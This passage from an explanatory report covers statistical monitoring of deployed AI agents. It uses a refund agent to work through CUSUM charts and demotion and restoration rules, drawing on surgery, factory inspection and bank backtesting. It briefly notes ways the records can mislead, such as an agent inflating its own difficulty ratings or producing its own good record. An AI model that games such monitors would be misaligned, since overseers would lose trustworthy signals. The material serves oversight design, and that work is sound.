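Solozobov concludes that operators have to check against true outcomes at regular intervals, whatever the proxies show. For refunds, the random audit can do this the same day, since a person can compare the agent's decision with the shop's policy as soon as it is made. Some errors, such as certain software bugs, can't be confirmed until they appear.

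### When people correct the agent

When staff step in to prevent a mistake, they also change the error record. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) studies this effect in hospitals. When a program predicts that a patient is at high risk of septic shock, doctors tend to give antibiotics. If the patient then stays well, the program appears to have been wrong, even though its warning may have prevented the shock.

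Looking only at untreated patients avoids that mistake but creates another, because those are mostly patients the program rated low-risk. In simulations where the program had become least accurate for high-risk patients, a monitor generally took longer to detect the drop in accuracy the more closely doctors followed the program's predictions. The usual statistical correction gives more weight to untreated patients who resemble the treated ones. When doctors followed the predictions most closely, a monitor using this correction detected nothing, even though it had the exact probability that each patient would be treated.

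Feng and colleagues propose a monitor that uses a form of CUSUM to compare predicted and actual outcomes among untreated patients with the same predicted risk. It gives valid results if doctors' decisions depend only on the predicted risk and other recorded facts. If doctors also act on unrecorded facts, the monitor still works as long as the resulting bias stays constant over time.

The researchers tested their monitor on records of 2,434 surgical patients, using a model that predicted nausea after an operation. They had trained the model on data up to May 2019. The monitor started in December 2019 and raised an alarm in late 2020, after the hospital had changed its use of anti-nausea drugs and the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery. Nobody knows exactly when the model's predictions went wrong, so the detection delay is unknown.

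After a demotion, a person at the refund shop checks each refund before the money moves. If that person corrects 80% of the mistakes, a degraded agent's 6% error rate appears as 1.2% in the payments, which is lower than the error rate of a sound agent working alone. The shop should therefore save the agent's proposed decision before anyone changes it, and label the proposal instead of the payment.

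The second form appears when staff review only some refunds. Suppose they review every refund above €200 and then lower the limit to €100. The refunds that the agent still handles alone are now smaller and probably easier, so their error rate drops, which may hide a fault that starts in the same week. A chart that has only ever counted refunds below €100 isn't affected, because it compares like with like, as the hospital monitor does. This works when staff choose refunds by the limit alone. If they also pick out refunds that look odd, the chart is reliable only while they catch about the same share of errors as before.

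The reviewer's approvals are imperfect labels too, because people who see the agent's answer before judging a case come to approve it out of habit. For the audited refunds, the shop can avoid this by having the reviewer decide each case from the customer's message and the order before seeing the agent's answer, and then compare the two.

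## Surgery, factory inspection and bank models: longer records of similar rules

Surgeons, factory inspectors and bank supervisors had to tell bad luck from declining performance long before anyone deployed an AI agent, and their rules resemble the charts above. Each field also had to decide what to do after an alarm, which the mathematics doesn't determine.

### A cluster of deaths in one surgeon's series

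Between June 1987 and February 1993, the surgeon Marc de Leval performed 104 arterial switch operations at a London children's hospital, on newborn babies whose two main arteries were connected the wrong way round. One of the first 52 babies died. Patients 53, 55, 59, 63, 64, 67 and 68 also died. After the deaths of patients 55 and 64, de Leval visited a hospital with lower mortality. He retrained at another after patient 68, and only one of his next 36 patients died. In *Analysis of a cluster of surgical failures* (1994), de Leval, Francois and colleagues asked whether chance could explain the cluster and how early a chart would have signalled it.

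If the true mortality rate was 5%, the chance of seven deaths in 16 operations is about 6 in a million. That figure overstates the evidence, because those 16 operations were picked out after the deaths were known. A series of 104 operations contains 89 stretches of 16 consecutive operations, so the chance of such a cluster anywhere in the series is still at most about 1 in 2,000.

Their chart tested for a rise in mortality from 2% to 5%. Using log-likelihood ratios, each death adds 0.92 to a running total and each survival subtracts 0.031. The chart had an "alert" line, for 80% confidence that mortality had passed 2%, and an "alarm" line, for 95%. On this scale, the lines are at 1.39 and 2.94. The total crossed the alert line at patient 59 and the alarm line at patient 64. Four babies died after the alert and two after the alarm, though nobody can know whether stopping would have saved them.

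Although de Leval and colleagues call this a CUSUM, it is a running total that never resets to zero. It stood at −0.67 after the first 52 operations, so the later deaths first had to bring it back up to zero. A chart with the reset would have crossed the same two lines one death sooner, the first at patient 55 and the second by patient 63. By the formulas given earlier, it would give a false alarm less than once in 1,000 operations, which would take more than 50 years at de Leval's pace.

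They also tried counting near misses, an idea borrowed from aviation. A near miss was a baby who had to go back on the heart-lung machine after the team tried to take the baby off it. A chart of deaths and near misses together, tuned to a rise from 5% to 10%, would have given the alert at patient 49 and the alarm at patient 59. Near misses were more common than deaths, so counting them provided evidence faster. They were an imperfect substitute for deaths, though, because they continued after the retraining (four among the last 34 patients), and none of those babies died. Two decades later, Jensen, Ntsinjana and colleagues reviewed the choice of measures again at the same hospital in *Performance monitoring of the arterial switch operation* (2015).

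De Leval's first reactions to the deaths may have made things worse. After the visits he changed several techniques at once and tended to stop giving phenoxybenzamine, a drug that the later analysis linked to better survival, though with only nine deaths the evidence for that link is weak. When he retrained, he copied another surgeon's whole procedure in every detail. De Leval and colleagues warn against borrowing parts of another hospital's protocol before anyone has identified the cause of the problem. A shop that edits its refund agent's prompt after every alarm runs a similar risk, and restoring a complete earlier configuration is probably safer.

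### Scoring each case against its own risk

The chart for the switch operations gave every patient the same expected risk. In adult heart surgery, risks differ so much that such a chart mostly measures who gets the difficult patients. In *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000) studied 6,994 operations at one British centre, where 6.6% of patients died within 30 days. They used patients' ages and illnesses to estimate each one's preoperative risk of death, which ranged from 2.5% to 86%.

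Their chart keeps the CUSUM's reset and threshold but scores each case against its own risk p:

- after a failure, the score is ln(R/(1 − p + R × p));
- after a success, the score is −ln(1 − p + R × p).

R is the rise the chart should detect, as a multiple of the odds of failure, p/(1 − p). With R set at 2, a death scores +0.67 if the patient's risk was 2.5%, but only +0.26 if it was 54%. Survival scores −0.024 for the first patient and −0.43 for the second.

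The adjustment changed two conclusions. Patients of the centre's trainee surgeons had a mortality rate of just 2.5%, and an unadjusted chart signalled in March 1995 that the trainees were better than their colleagues. But they had been given straightforward cases, and a senior surgeon took over when an operation went badly. On the adjusted chart, they did only as well as expected. The unadjusted chart also raised an alarm for one experienced surgeon at the end of 1994, but the adjusted chart did not.

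For the refund agent, R is about 3.13, because multiplying the odds of an error by 3.13 raises a 2% error rate to 6%. The table gives the scores for three kinds of refund.

| Kind of refund | Error rate when sound | Error rate when degraded | Score for an error | Score for a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple return | 1% | 3.1% | +1.12 | −0.021 |
| Ordinary | 2% | 6% | +1.10 | −0.042 |
| Partly returned bundle | 10% | 25.8% | +0.95 | −0.193 |

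Two errors in ten bundle refunds add 0.35 to the adjusted chart. On the ordinary chart they would add 1.86.

Suppose the shop starts giving the agent bundle refunds, which grow to a quarter of its work, with the rest still ordinary refunds. A sound agent's overall error rate doubles to 4%. An unadjusted chart designed for an ARL0 of 10,000 would now give a false alarm about every 450 tasks. An adjusted chart can keep the ARL0 at 10,000. If a fault multiplies the odds of error by 3.13 on every kind of refund, the adjusted chart detects it after about 107 tasks instead of the usual 160, because each bundle refund provides several times as much evidence as an ordinary one.

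As with any change of baseline, someone still has to decide whether a 10% error rate on bundles is acceptable, and a plain count of errors is more useful for that decision than the adjusted chart.

The expected risks also have to be estimated. Steiner and colleagues fitted theirs to 2,218 operations with 143 deaths, then re-estimated them 1,000 times from resampled data to test how much the charts depended on them. The trainees' result held up, but the experienced surgeon's chart briefly crossed the limit in mid-1995 under the less favourable estimates. A shop that has seen ten errors in 100 bundle refunds knows only that the error rate lies between about 5% and 18%.

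Whoever rates the difficulty can also distort the chart. Steiner and colleagues point out that some risk factors depend on the surgeon's own judgement, so a surgeon can raise the predicted risks, knowingly or not, until the results always look better than expected. The shop should therefore take difficulty from the order record, not from the agent's estimate of how hard the refund was.

Steiner and colleagues compared their scores with a simpler method that adds up actual deaths minus predicted ones. With both charts set to give a false alarm every 9,600 patients, their chart took an average of 215 patients to detect a doubling of the odds of death, and the simpler one took 485. They also criticize the chart in *Cumulative risk adjusted mortality chart for detecting changes in death rate*, which tests the most recent operations against all the earlier ones. Because its baseline keeps updating,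 it can miss a slow decline, as can the moving limits in the agent experiments.

### Watching many doctors at once

*Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applied a risk-adjusted SPRT to old records from two British scandals. One involved Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered many of his patients, and the other involved children's heart surgery in Bristol. *An initial synthesis of statistical sources* (Spiegelhalter, 1999), written for the public inquiry into Bristol, had already compared the hospital with other specialist centres from 1984 to 1995.

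Anyone who runs a test on such records after the fact already knows which doctor to test, but a health service doesn't know this beforehand. Suppose a service tests 1,000 doctors, one of them dangerous, and accepts a 5% risk of failing each good one. Up to 50 good doctors would then fail along with the dangerous one, so an investigator who picked one of the 51 at random would almost certainly be investigating an innocent person.

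Lowering the risk of failing a good doctor to 0.1% leaves about one good doctor among the failures. It also raises the SPRT's upper line from 2.89 to 6.80 (with a 10% risk of passing a dangerous doctor), so a dangerous doctor keeps practising for more than twice as long before failing the test. The service has to weigh that delay against the harm that false accusations do to good doctors.

Charts that run continuously have the same problem. At the centre that Steiner and colleagues studied, the chart would have given a false alarm about once every nine years. If 100 similar centres each kept such a chart, they would get about 11 false alarms a year between them.

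Applying many tests to one record also makes an alarm more likely. Poloniecki, Sismanidis and colleagues, in *Retrospective cohort study of false alarm rates*, ran seven tests on all 371 patients of a heart transplant programme that had been operating since 1986 and was suspended in September 2000. Every test found high mortality at some stage, but only three, including the SPRT and the CUSUM, still put deaths above the benchmark at the end of the series. The benchmark was 15% mortality, used in place of a national average, which was unavailable. A hospital that picks its test after seeing the results can therefore justify either suspending or continuing a programme, so it should choose the test and the benchmark beforehand.

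### Switching rules in factory inspection

Buyers of manufactured goods often inspect a random sample from each delivery, or lot, and accept or reject the whole lot based on the result. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) includes switching rules, which use a supplier's recent record to determine how strictly inspectors judge the next lot. The international standard, ISO 2859-1, has the same conditions for the switches below, according to SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*.

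| Move | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened inspection | Inspectors reject two lots out of five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | They accept five lots in a row |
| Tightened to discontinued | Rejected lots under tightened inspection reach five |

After a discontinuation, the American standard lets inspection resume, at the tightened level, only once the supplier has taken corrective action. Only a lot's first inspection counts, so a supplier can't improve its record by repairing a rejected lot and resubmitting it. For the same reason, the shop labels the agent's proposed refund rather than the payment a reviewer has corrected.

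A good supplier will sometimes fail twice in five lots by chance. Suppose inspectors accept 95% of its lots. The first rejection comes after 20 lots on average. Another then has to come within the next four, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. Those four lots, or fewer if the second rejection comes early, add 3.7 lots on average. In the other 81.5% of cases the wait starts again, so the average wait L satisfies

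L = 20 + 3.7 + 0.815 × L,

which gives about 128 lots. The equation has the same form as the one for the small CUSUM example earlier, because the switching rule is itself a CUSUM. A rejected lot adds four points, an accepted lot subtracts one, the total stops at zero, and the alarm comes at five.

The rules impose tightened inspection readily but seldom lead to discontinuation for a good supplier. Tightened inspection allows fewer defects, so the good supplier's lots will pass less often. If 90% pass, the supplier needs about seven lots on average to get five acceptances in a row, and the chance that it collects five rejections first and faces discontinuation is about 1.2%. For a bad supplier whose lots pass tightened inspection only half the time, that chance is 85%.

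The shop could treat each day's 100 refunds as a lot and reject any day with five or more errors, which a sound agent has about 5% of the time. A switching rule that demotes the agent after two rejected days in five gives a false alarm about every 12,400 tasks and catches a rise in the error rate to 6% after about 277. Demoting the agent after seven errors in one day is simpler and does better on both counts, with a false alarm about every 25,000 tasks and detection after about 250, because the switching rule can't act before the second bad day. The switching rule is faster at catching a rise to 3%, taking about 1,540 tasks compared with 3,200 for the seven-error rule. Inspectors use the switching rule because they have to decide on every lot anyway, and counting rejected lots needs no further calculation.

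ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1999) says its purpose is to induce suppliers to maintain quality through "the economic and psychological pressure of lot non-acceptance". Suppliers with a consistently good record can earn reduced inspection, and the latest edition (2026) adds a procedure for skipping inspection of some randomly chosen lots. One rejected lot under reduced inspection returns the supplier to normal inspection.

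### Traffic lights for bank models

Large banks may use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against trading losses. Each day, such a model estimates the value at risk, a figure that the bank's loss should exceed on only 1% of days. A day with a larger loss is called an exception. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervisors, introduced its test of these models in *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996).

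The Basel Committee's current rules, in *Internal models approach*, count exceptions over 250 trading days. Up to four exceptions put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone, and ten or more in the red zone. The committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the binomial probabilities behind these limits, and the table is derived from them.

| True share of days with an exception | Green | Amber | Red |
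|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A correct model thus leaves the green zone in about 11% of 250-day periods, and has a 68% chance of doing so at least once over ten separate periods. A model that produces exceptions at twice the intended rate stays in the green zone 44% of the time. The Committee concluded that no single limit could make it rare both to flag a correct model and to pass a faulty one, so it adopted three zones.

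A bank in the amber zone has to hold more capital. In the green zone the supervisor multiplies the model's risk figure by 1.50. Five exceptions raise the multiplier to 1.70, which means 13% more capital, and nine raise it to 1.92. In the red zone it is 2.00, and the supervisor may forbid the bank to use the model. The Committee chose the increases to correct for the model's shortfall in coverage. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest a model that covers 98% of days, and a multiplier about 13% higher would restore 99% coverage if trading results followed a bell curve.

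Because the increases are gradual, a false alarm does little harm. A correct model's multiplier averages about 1.53 over all outcomes, 1.7% above the minimum. A model with twice the proper number of exceptions averages about 1.66, 11% above the minimum. The difference is modest, but it doesn't require the supervisor to decide which model is sound.

Single trading desks face a harsher consequence, but at a much higher limit. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in 12 months has to calculate its capital by the regulators' standard formula, which is close to a demotion. Because the limit is so high, a correct model almost never exceeds it, but a desk whose losses exceed the forecast on 5% of days, five times too often, also stays within it about half the time. The desk must also pass a similar limit on a lower loss forecast, which may catch some of the desks that the first limit misses.

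Two of the rules for counting exceptions would suit an agent's error stream. If the bank can't produce the day's result or the model's figure, the day counts as an exception, so missing data can't make a model look good. A shop that counted every refund without a usable label as an error would notice a broken check within days. The bank also has to count exceptions twice, once with its actual results and once with the results it would have had if the previous evening's positions had stayed unchanged. The larger count applies, so profitable trades during the day can't hide a bad forecast.

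### What an alarm leads to

| Field | What triggers a response | First response | Severe response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | The chart crosses its limit | An independent doctor reviews the deaths | Retraining, or suspension of the programme |
| Factory inspection | Two rejected lots in five | Stricter sampling | No further inspection until the supplier corrects the fault |
| Banking | Five exceptions in 250 days | 13% more capital | Loss of the model |

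These fields generally tolerate fewer false alarms when each one does more harm. A supplier wrongly put on stricter inspection stays there for about seven lots, and a bank whose correct model is wrongly flagged has to hold somewhat more capital for a year. An inquiry can damage a surgeon's reputation, so Steiner and colleagues chose a limit that gives a false alarm only once in nine years. Wrongly demoting a refund agent takes up some of the shop's staff time, so the harm is closer to that of a false alarm in a factory than in a hospital.

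The fields also differ in whether they look for a cause. Steiner and colleagues want a clinically informed but independent assessor to examine the deaths that triggered an alarm, since the cause may be the aftercare, another member of the team, or a risk factor missing from the model. The factory rules and the Basel multipliers depend only on the count. They are quicker and harder to dispute, but under the 1989 standard a supplier can return to normal inspection after five good lots without anybody knowing what went wrong. Its successor for American military purchasing, *MIL-STD-1916*, also requires that the supplier has corrected the cause.

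### How agents differ

An agent produces evidence much faster than a surgeon or a bank model. De Leval's 104 operations took almost six years and a bank's 250 observations take one year, while the refund agent handles 104 tasks in about a day and 250 in two and a half days. The shop can therefore set a much lower false alarm rate than a hospital could and still find a fault within days, provided it gets its labels promptly.

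Agents also exist in many copies. Suppose a supplier runs the same refund agent for 200 shops, each with 100 refunds a day and its own chart with an ARL0 of 10,000. The supplier gets two false alarms a day. If each shop's agent breaks down once in three years, a real fault occurs about every five and a half days, so there are 11 false alarms for every real fault. Raising each ARL0 to a million cuts the false alarms to one every 50 days, or about one for every nine real faults. Detection then takes 330 tasks instead of 160, which means about seven more wrong refunds per fault. A health service can't easily do the same, because its doctors see too few patients.

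The copies also share a model, so they can all fail together, which 200 surgeons are very unlikely to do. If an update degrades every copy, a chart of their pooled results reaches its usual 160 tasks within about 12 minutes, assuming a steady flow of refunds and immediate labels. The supplier still needs the separate charts, because a fault in one shop's policy file raises the pooled error rate by only 0.02 percentage points. Alarms in many shops on the same day suggest a fault in the model or a shared tool.

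Finally, an agent can change completely overnight. The ISO standard applies to a continuing series of lots from one producer using one production process, and requires each process to be treated separately. A new model version is arguably a new process, so even a long record of the old version may be weak evidence about the new one. The shop therefore has reason to audit more refunds after an announced update instead of waiting for the chart to signal. A sudden change can also be easier to undo. De Leval had to learn another surgeon's procedure to recover his results, but a supplier that has kept the old version can restore it the same day.

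## Demotion and restoration rules

After an alarm, the shop still has to decide how much authority the agent loses, which refunds the loss covers, and what evidence restores it. Control charts don't settle these questions. Designers of agent systems published several sets of rules for them in 2026, most of which withdraw authority quickly and restore it slowly.

### Proposals for AI agents

*Soei* (Khan and Kumar, 2026) proposes five levels of autonomy for coding agents, with a gate before each of the higher ones. For example, an agent would need independent checks behind at least 95% of the tasks it reports as complete before it could run its own sub-agents. If replayed tests or live work later pushed a measure past its limit, the agent would automatically drop a level. In 45 recorded sessions, all from one developer, only 42% of the to-do items that agents marked complete after editing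 code had a check behind them, and the prototype counts a check even if it failed. The prototype only observes, and the part that would enforce the gates does not exist yet.

The false-alarm rate of a demotion limit, such as a 95% success rate, depends on the number of tasks in the test. An agent whose true success rate is 96% falls below that limit in about 21% of tests with 100 tasks and about 5% of tests with 1,000.

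Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, track how often a person has to correct each of an agent's skills. Their software would demote a skill when its correction rate passes a limit, for which they give no value. A skill must meet the same conditions for restoration as for promotion: a lower correction rate than three windows of work earlier, a rate below a second limit, and a person's sign-off. The comparison with earlier work is a poor test of an agent that is already good, though it suits one that is still learning. A good refund agent makes fewer errors than it did three days earlier on only about 40% of days, and it fails the test if it made no errors on either day.

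*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems, recommends at least three, five or eight work cycles before a promotion, depending on the level. One critical error or two consecutive cycles above an error limit leads to immediate demotion, which any team member can trigger. If a cycle is a day and the limit is 4%, a sound refund agent exceeds the limit two days in a row about once every 41,000 refunds, and a degraded one does so after about 330. This two-day rule performs between a daily limit of seven errors and one of eight.

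A rule that demotes an agent quickly after a sudden drop can still miss a slow decline. In *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026) simulated a rule that lowers an agent's level as soon as a readiness score drops by more than 0.10 between two readings, and raises it only after three good readings in a row. When readiness collapsed suddenly, this quick rule reacted in the same interval, while a symmetric rule that needed three readings in both directions took two intervals longer. When the same decline was spread over 5 to 20 intervals, the quick rule left authority too high for 15.9 to 18.9 of the 20 degraded intervals, against about 10 for the symmetric rule, because few single drops were large enough to trigger it. A CUSUM avoids this weakness because it adds up small amounts of evidence.

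*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) ties an agent's authority to evidence that applies to current conditions. A test of one model stops counting when another model replaces it. A trading agent tested in calm markets can lose part of its authority when markets turn volatile, although the agent hasn't changed. New evidence can restore the authority, up to a ceiling that the agent's owner sets. Drift detectors and other monitors supply evidence and a separate policy decides how much authority the agent has, so the false-alarm rate depends on which monitors the operator installs.

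Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, also fix a ceiling on an agent's authority when the user grants it. Below the ceiling, authority can shrink freely but can grow only on evidence. A good record can't raise the ceiling, because the agent may be able to produce that record itself. Suppose the refund shop sets the ceiling at €200 per refund. A fault that lasts for the usual 160 tasks then produces about ten wrong refunds and costs at most about €1,900 in overpayments, whatever the agent's record was beforehand. Zhang and Zhang also name a "false invalidation rate", which is how often harmless changes suspend an agent, but they leave measuring it to future experiments.

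Where these proposals give a trigger for demotion, they specify a threshold but not a false-alarm rate. Error guarantees do exist for related decisions. The test by Sadhuka and colleagues lets the user set the false-alarm rate for stopping a single run. Bhardwaj and colleagues limit the chance of ever certifying an unreliable agent, however often someone checks the evidence. Their certificate is permanent by design, and in a test it stayed in force through 340 failures in a row, whereas six errors in a row raise an alarm on the refund agent's CUSUM. An agent promoted under such a guarantee therefore still needs a separate monitor.

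### A limit of 5% in an hour

Practitioners tend to give more concrete advice. A post on tianpan.co, a blog about building AI systems, recommends automatic demotion when the error rate exceeds 5% over one hour, when people override the agent twice as often as usual over four hours, or when a single transaction exceeds a hard monetary limit. The effect of the 5% rule depends on how many tasks the agent completes in that hour.

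| Tasks in the hour | Errors that trigger demotion | Chance per hour for a sound agent (2%) | Chance per hour for a degraded agent (6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 18% | 46% |
| 19 | 1 | 32% | 69% |
| 20 | 2 | 6% | 34% |
| 100 | 6 | 1.5% | 56% |
| 400 | 21 | 0.008% | 76% |

If the refund shop's 100 daily tasks arrive evenly over ten hours, a single error in an hour's 10 tasks exceeds the 5% limit and triggers demotion. The rule then works the same way as the zero-tolerance rule and demotes a sound agent nearly twice a day. A sound agent's risk of demotion is 32% in an hour with 19 refunds but only 6% in an hour with 20, because one error in 20 is exactly 5% and does not exceed the limit.

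At 400 tasks an hour, a sound agent triggers the rule about once in 13,000 hours, but the rule is now very slow to detect smaller declines. An agent whose error rate has risen to 3% exceeds the limit in about 1% of hours, so it completes about 38,000 tasks and makes about 380 extra errors before the alarm. A CUSUM tuned to detect a 3% error rate, with one false alarm every 100,000 tasks, raises the alarm after about 1,940 tasks.

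The override rule has a similar flaw. If staff override every incorrect refund and no others, two errors among the 40 refunds in a four-hour window bring the override rate to at least double the baseline. An agent whose error rate hasn't risen makes two or more errors in 19% of windows.

The post's example standard for promotion is an error rate below 0.5%, sustained for 500 operations or 30 days, whichever takes longer. The refund agent has about a 1 in 400 chance of meeting it over 500 tasks, and almost no chance over the 3,000 tasks it handles in 30 days. A shop that copied the post's demotion and promotion thresholds would demote a sound agent on its first day and never restore it. The post presents these figures only as examples and recommends basing thresholds on failure rates measured under supervision, which would avoid this problem.

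### The cost of a needless demotion

Suppose the shop uses an SPRT to decide whether to restore a demoted agent, testing an error rate of 2% against 6% with a 5% risk of each kind of mistake. By Wald's approximation, a sound agent passes after about 140 reviewed refunds on average, so a needless demotion takes about a day and a half of staff time.

The next table covers 10,000 refunds during which one real fault occurs. The last column shows how many more wrong refunds the degraded agent makes before the alarm than a sound agent would.

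| ARL0 | Needless demotions | Needless reviews | Extra wrong refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1,400 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 140 | 6.4 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 14 | 9.8 |

Lowering ARL0 from 10,000 to 1,000 adds nine needless demotions and 1,260 reviews and prevents about three wrong refunds, or about 400 reviews for each error avoided. Lowering it from 100,000 to 10,000 adds only about 37 reviews per error avoided, so the middle setting of 10,000 looks sensible if faults are that frequent.

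The calculation leaves out the mistakes that reviewers catch during a needless demotion. A sound agent makes about 25 errors in 1,260 refunds, and a reviewer who catches 80% of them prevents about 20, far more than the earlier alarm does. But the shop could get the same benefit by reviewing any 1,260 refunds, with or without an alarm. At €40 per wrong refund, reviewing a sound agent's work prevents €0.64 of losses per refund, so if a review costs less than that, the shop shouldn't have granted the agent autonomy.

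If a review costs €1, the net cost is €0.36. The 1,260 needless reviews then cost about €450, while the earlier alarm saves about €130. The same prices give a best value for ARL0. Each time ARL0 grows by a factor of 2.7, the delay grows by about 37 tasks, or 1.5 wrong refunds. Balancing that against the reviews saved gives

best ARL0 = (140/1.5) × T × (net cost of a review/cost of a wrong refund),

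where T is the average number of tasks between real faults. With a fault every 10,000 tasks, the best ARL0 is about 8,400. With a fault every three years, it is about 92,000. An agent that seldom breaks deserves a more patient monitor, because most of its alarms would be false.

The calculation still leaves out the longer wait for customers during a demotion, the chance that a few errors cost far more than €40, and the time the shop may need to repair a fault after finding it. It also assumes that the shop immediately has a correct label for every refund. With a random audit of 10% of refunds, each setting in the table has a much longer delay.

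### Whether false demotions are cheap

The tianpan.co post asserts, without giving data, that an unnecessary rollback does much less harm than a missed decline. There is a good case for this view. A demotion is reversible, the agent can keep drafting refunds, and customers are better protected while people check each one. Full review also gives the shop a label for every refund, so it soon finds out whether the alarm was false. But the post also calls demotion "damaging to trust".

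False demotions can also lead staff to take later alarms less seriously. If there is one real fault in 10,000 tasks, only one demotion in 11 is justified at an ARL0 of 1,000, compared with one in two at 10,000 and ten in 11 at 100,000. After ten false demotions, staff have good reason to think the next one is false too, and may approve the demoted agent's refunds without much thought.

A tired reviewer would spoil the restoration test. If the reviewer notices only a third of the errors, a degraded agent with a 6% error rate appears to have a rate of 2%, and the SPRT passes it about 95% of the time. Weber and Taneja similarly point out that a low correction rate can mean a competent agent or a reviewer who has stopped looking. They recommend planting known errors among the reviews. A reviewer who catches all 20 of 20 planted errors probably misses fewer than 14% of real ones, by the exact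 form of the rule of three.

The evidence that people stop paying attention is mostly about quiet periods. Weber and Taneja cite research on complacency, in which people relax because an automated system is nearly always right. Repeated false alarms can also make people less attentive. Hospital staff can hear so many from bedside monitors that they respond slowly or not at all, which is called alarm fatigue. Zhang and Zhang warn of "consent fatigue" when an agent keeps asking for permission, and list the number of reauthorizations among the burdens still to be measured. A false demotion every ten days could plausibly have a similar effect on refund reviewers. One every 100 days seems much less likely to, but nobody in this debate offers a measurement for this kind of work.

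### Demoting on a probability

Once the shop has estimated the cost of a false demotion and the cost of each task that a degraded agent handles before the alarm, it can use both in its demotion rule. Albert Shiryaev, a Soviet mathematician, worked out such a rule in the early 1960s. It also requires an estimate of how often faults begin. After every result, the shop updates the probability that a fault has already begun, and it demotes the agent once that probability reaches a fixed threshold. Shiryaev proved that this rule has the lowest average cost if results are independent and the chance that a fault begins is the same before every task.

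Call that chance ρ. In odds, the update is

new odds = (old odds + ρ)/(1 − ρ) × likelihood ratio of the latest result.

Suppose ρ is 1 in 10,000. After a long run of correct refunds, the probability of a fault settles at a floor of about 0.23%, because a fault may have started recently. This floor serves the same purpose as the CUSUM's reset to zero. One error then raises the probability to 0.7%, three in a row to 6%, and five in a row to 38%.

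The best threshold depends on the ratio between the cost of a false demotion and the cost of delay. A false demotion costs the shop about €50 (140 reviews at €0.36) and each task of delay costs €1.60, so one false demotion costs as much as about 32 tasks of delay. At that ratio, the best threshold is roughly 38%, by the same approximation that gave the best ARL0. If a false demotion cost twice as much, the best threshold would be about 55%. Even at the best threshold, about half of the shop's demotions would be false, which may surprise a manager who expects an alarm to mean the agent is probably broken.

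The rule's weak point is ρ, which a team that has seen only two or three faults has to guess. But the rule can also use outside information. For example, if a supplier's announcement raises the starting probability to 10%, two errors in a row are enough to cross the threshold.

Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, use the same kind of updating to choose how carefully to check an agent's work. The options in their model are no check, an independent reviewer, an automated test that may itself have degraded, and repeated sampling. They prove that if the choice of check affects neither later errors nor later signals, the best choice depends only on the current probability of degradation. In their simulations, adapting the check helped only if the signal was informative and the best check differed between the healthy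 and degraded states. The costs and error rates were invented, so the simulations test the mathematics but not whether the method is useful in practice.

For the refund shop, their condition gives a simple sum. If the shop can switch review on and off for each refund, a €1 review pays for itself when the expected saving exceeds €1:

(2% + 4% × probability of degradation) × 80% × €40 > €1.

That is true once the probability passes 28%. But the condition fails because a review also produces a label, which affects later signals. This extra information makes it worth starting to check more before the probability reaches 28%.

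### More auditing first, demotion later

The shop can use that information in a rule with two thresholds. Past the lower one, it audits more refunds but lets the agent keep paying them. Past the higher one, it demotes the agent. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), a design for running company work with agents, defines four suitable levels for an agent's work on a skill: "shadow" (it drafts but never acts), "assist" (a person approves each action), "autonomous-sampled" (a person spot-checks a share of the actions) and "full" (the agent acts freely and people audit later).

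Suppose the shop normally audits 10% of refunds at random. After any audited error, it audits every refund until the CUSUM returns to zero, and it demotes the agent if the chart reaches its alarm threshold first. With the threshold set for one false demotion in 10,000 refunds, this rule detects a rise to 6% after about 320 refunds. It averages about 18 audits a day for a sound agent. Auditing a constant 18 refunds a day, with the same rate of false demotions, takes about 560 refunds to detect the same rise. The two-stage rule therefore prevents about ten more wrong refunds per fault with the same amount of checking.

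A sound agent triggers the extra auditing about once every 550 refunds, and each episode adds about 43 audits. This is milder than a false demotion, because customers don't wait and the agent keeps its authority. Software can pick the additional refunds to audit, so nobody has to treat each episode as an emergency.

The tianpan.co post similarly reserves automatic demotion for clear failures. A person reviews slow upward trends and clusters of similar errors within 24 hours. For slow trends, the shop could let the CUSUM start the extra audits without waiting for that review.

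### Demoting part of the work

A shop can also demote the agent for only one kind of refund. *The Agentic Company OS* sets a level for each skill instead of for the whole agent. A sales agent may therefore qualify customers freely but only draft contracts, even during the same call. Refunds above a set amount need approval however well the agent does on other tasks. The levels are in a file that agents cannot edit, and the system logs every change to it.

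Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, describes agents that repair network faults at a large cloud provider. If the failure rate for one category of incident passes a limit within a time window, the agents drop to a lower level for that category. If failures rise across all categories, the whole system goes back to advising engineers. Malik, who works at Microsoft, reports that the agents resolve over 90% of well-understood incidents alone, but doesn't give the limits or say how many demotions they caused. The reported false-positive rate of below 5% is for unnecessary repairs, not unnecessary demotions. A limit on failures within a time window also has the same problem as the 5% hourly rule.

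If a fault affects one of the shop's ten product categories and the shop demotes only that category, staff review about ten refunds a day instead of 100. The restoration test still needs 140 reviewed refunds, so a sound agent takes 14 days to pass it, compared with a day and a half if the shop demotes every category. The total staff time is the same. The shop could shorten the wait by having the repaired agent decide 140 old refunds from that category for which the shop already knows the correct outcomes, provided the agent has no stored memory of them. Khan and Kumar plan a similar store of replayable tasks for checking coding agents after an upgrade.

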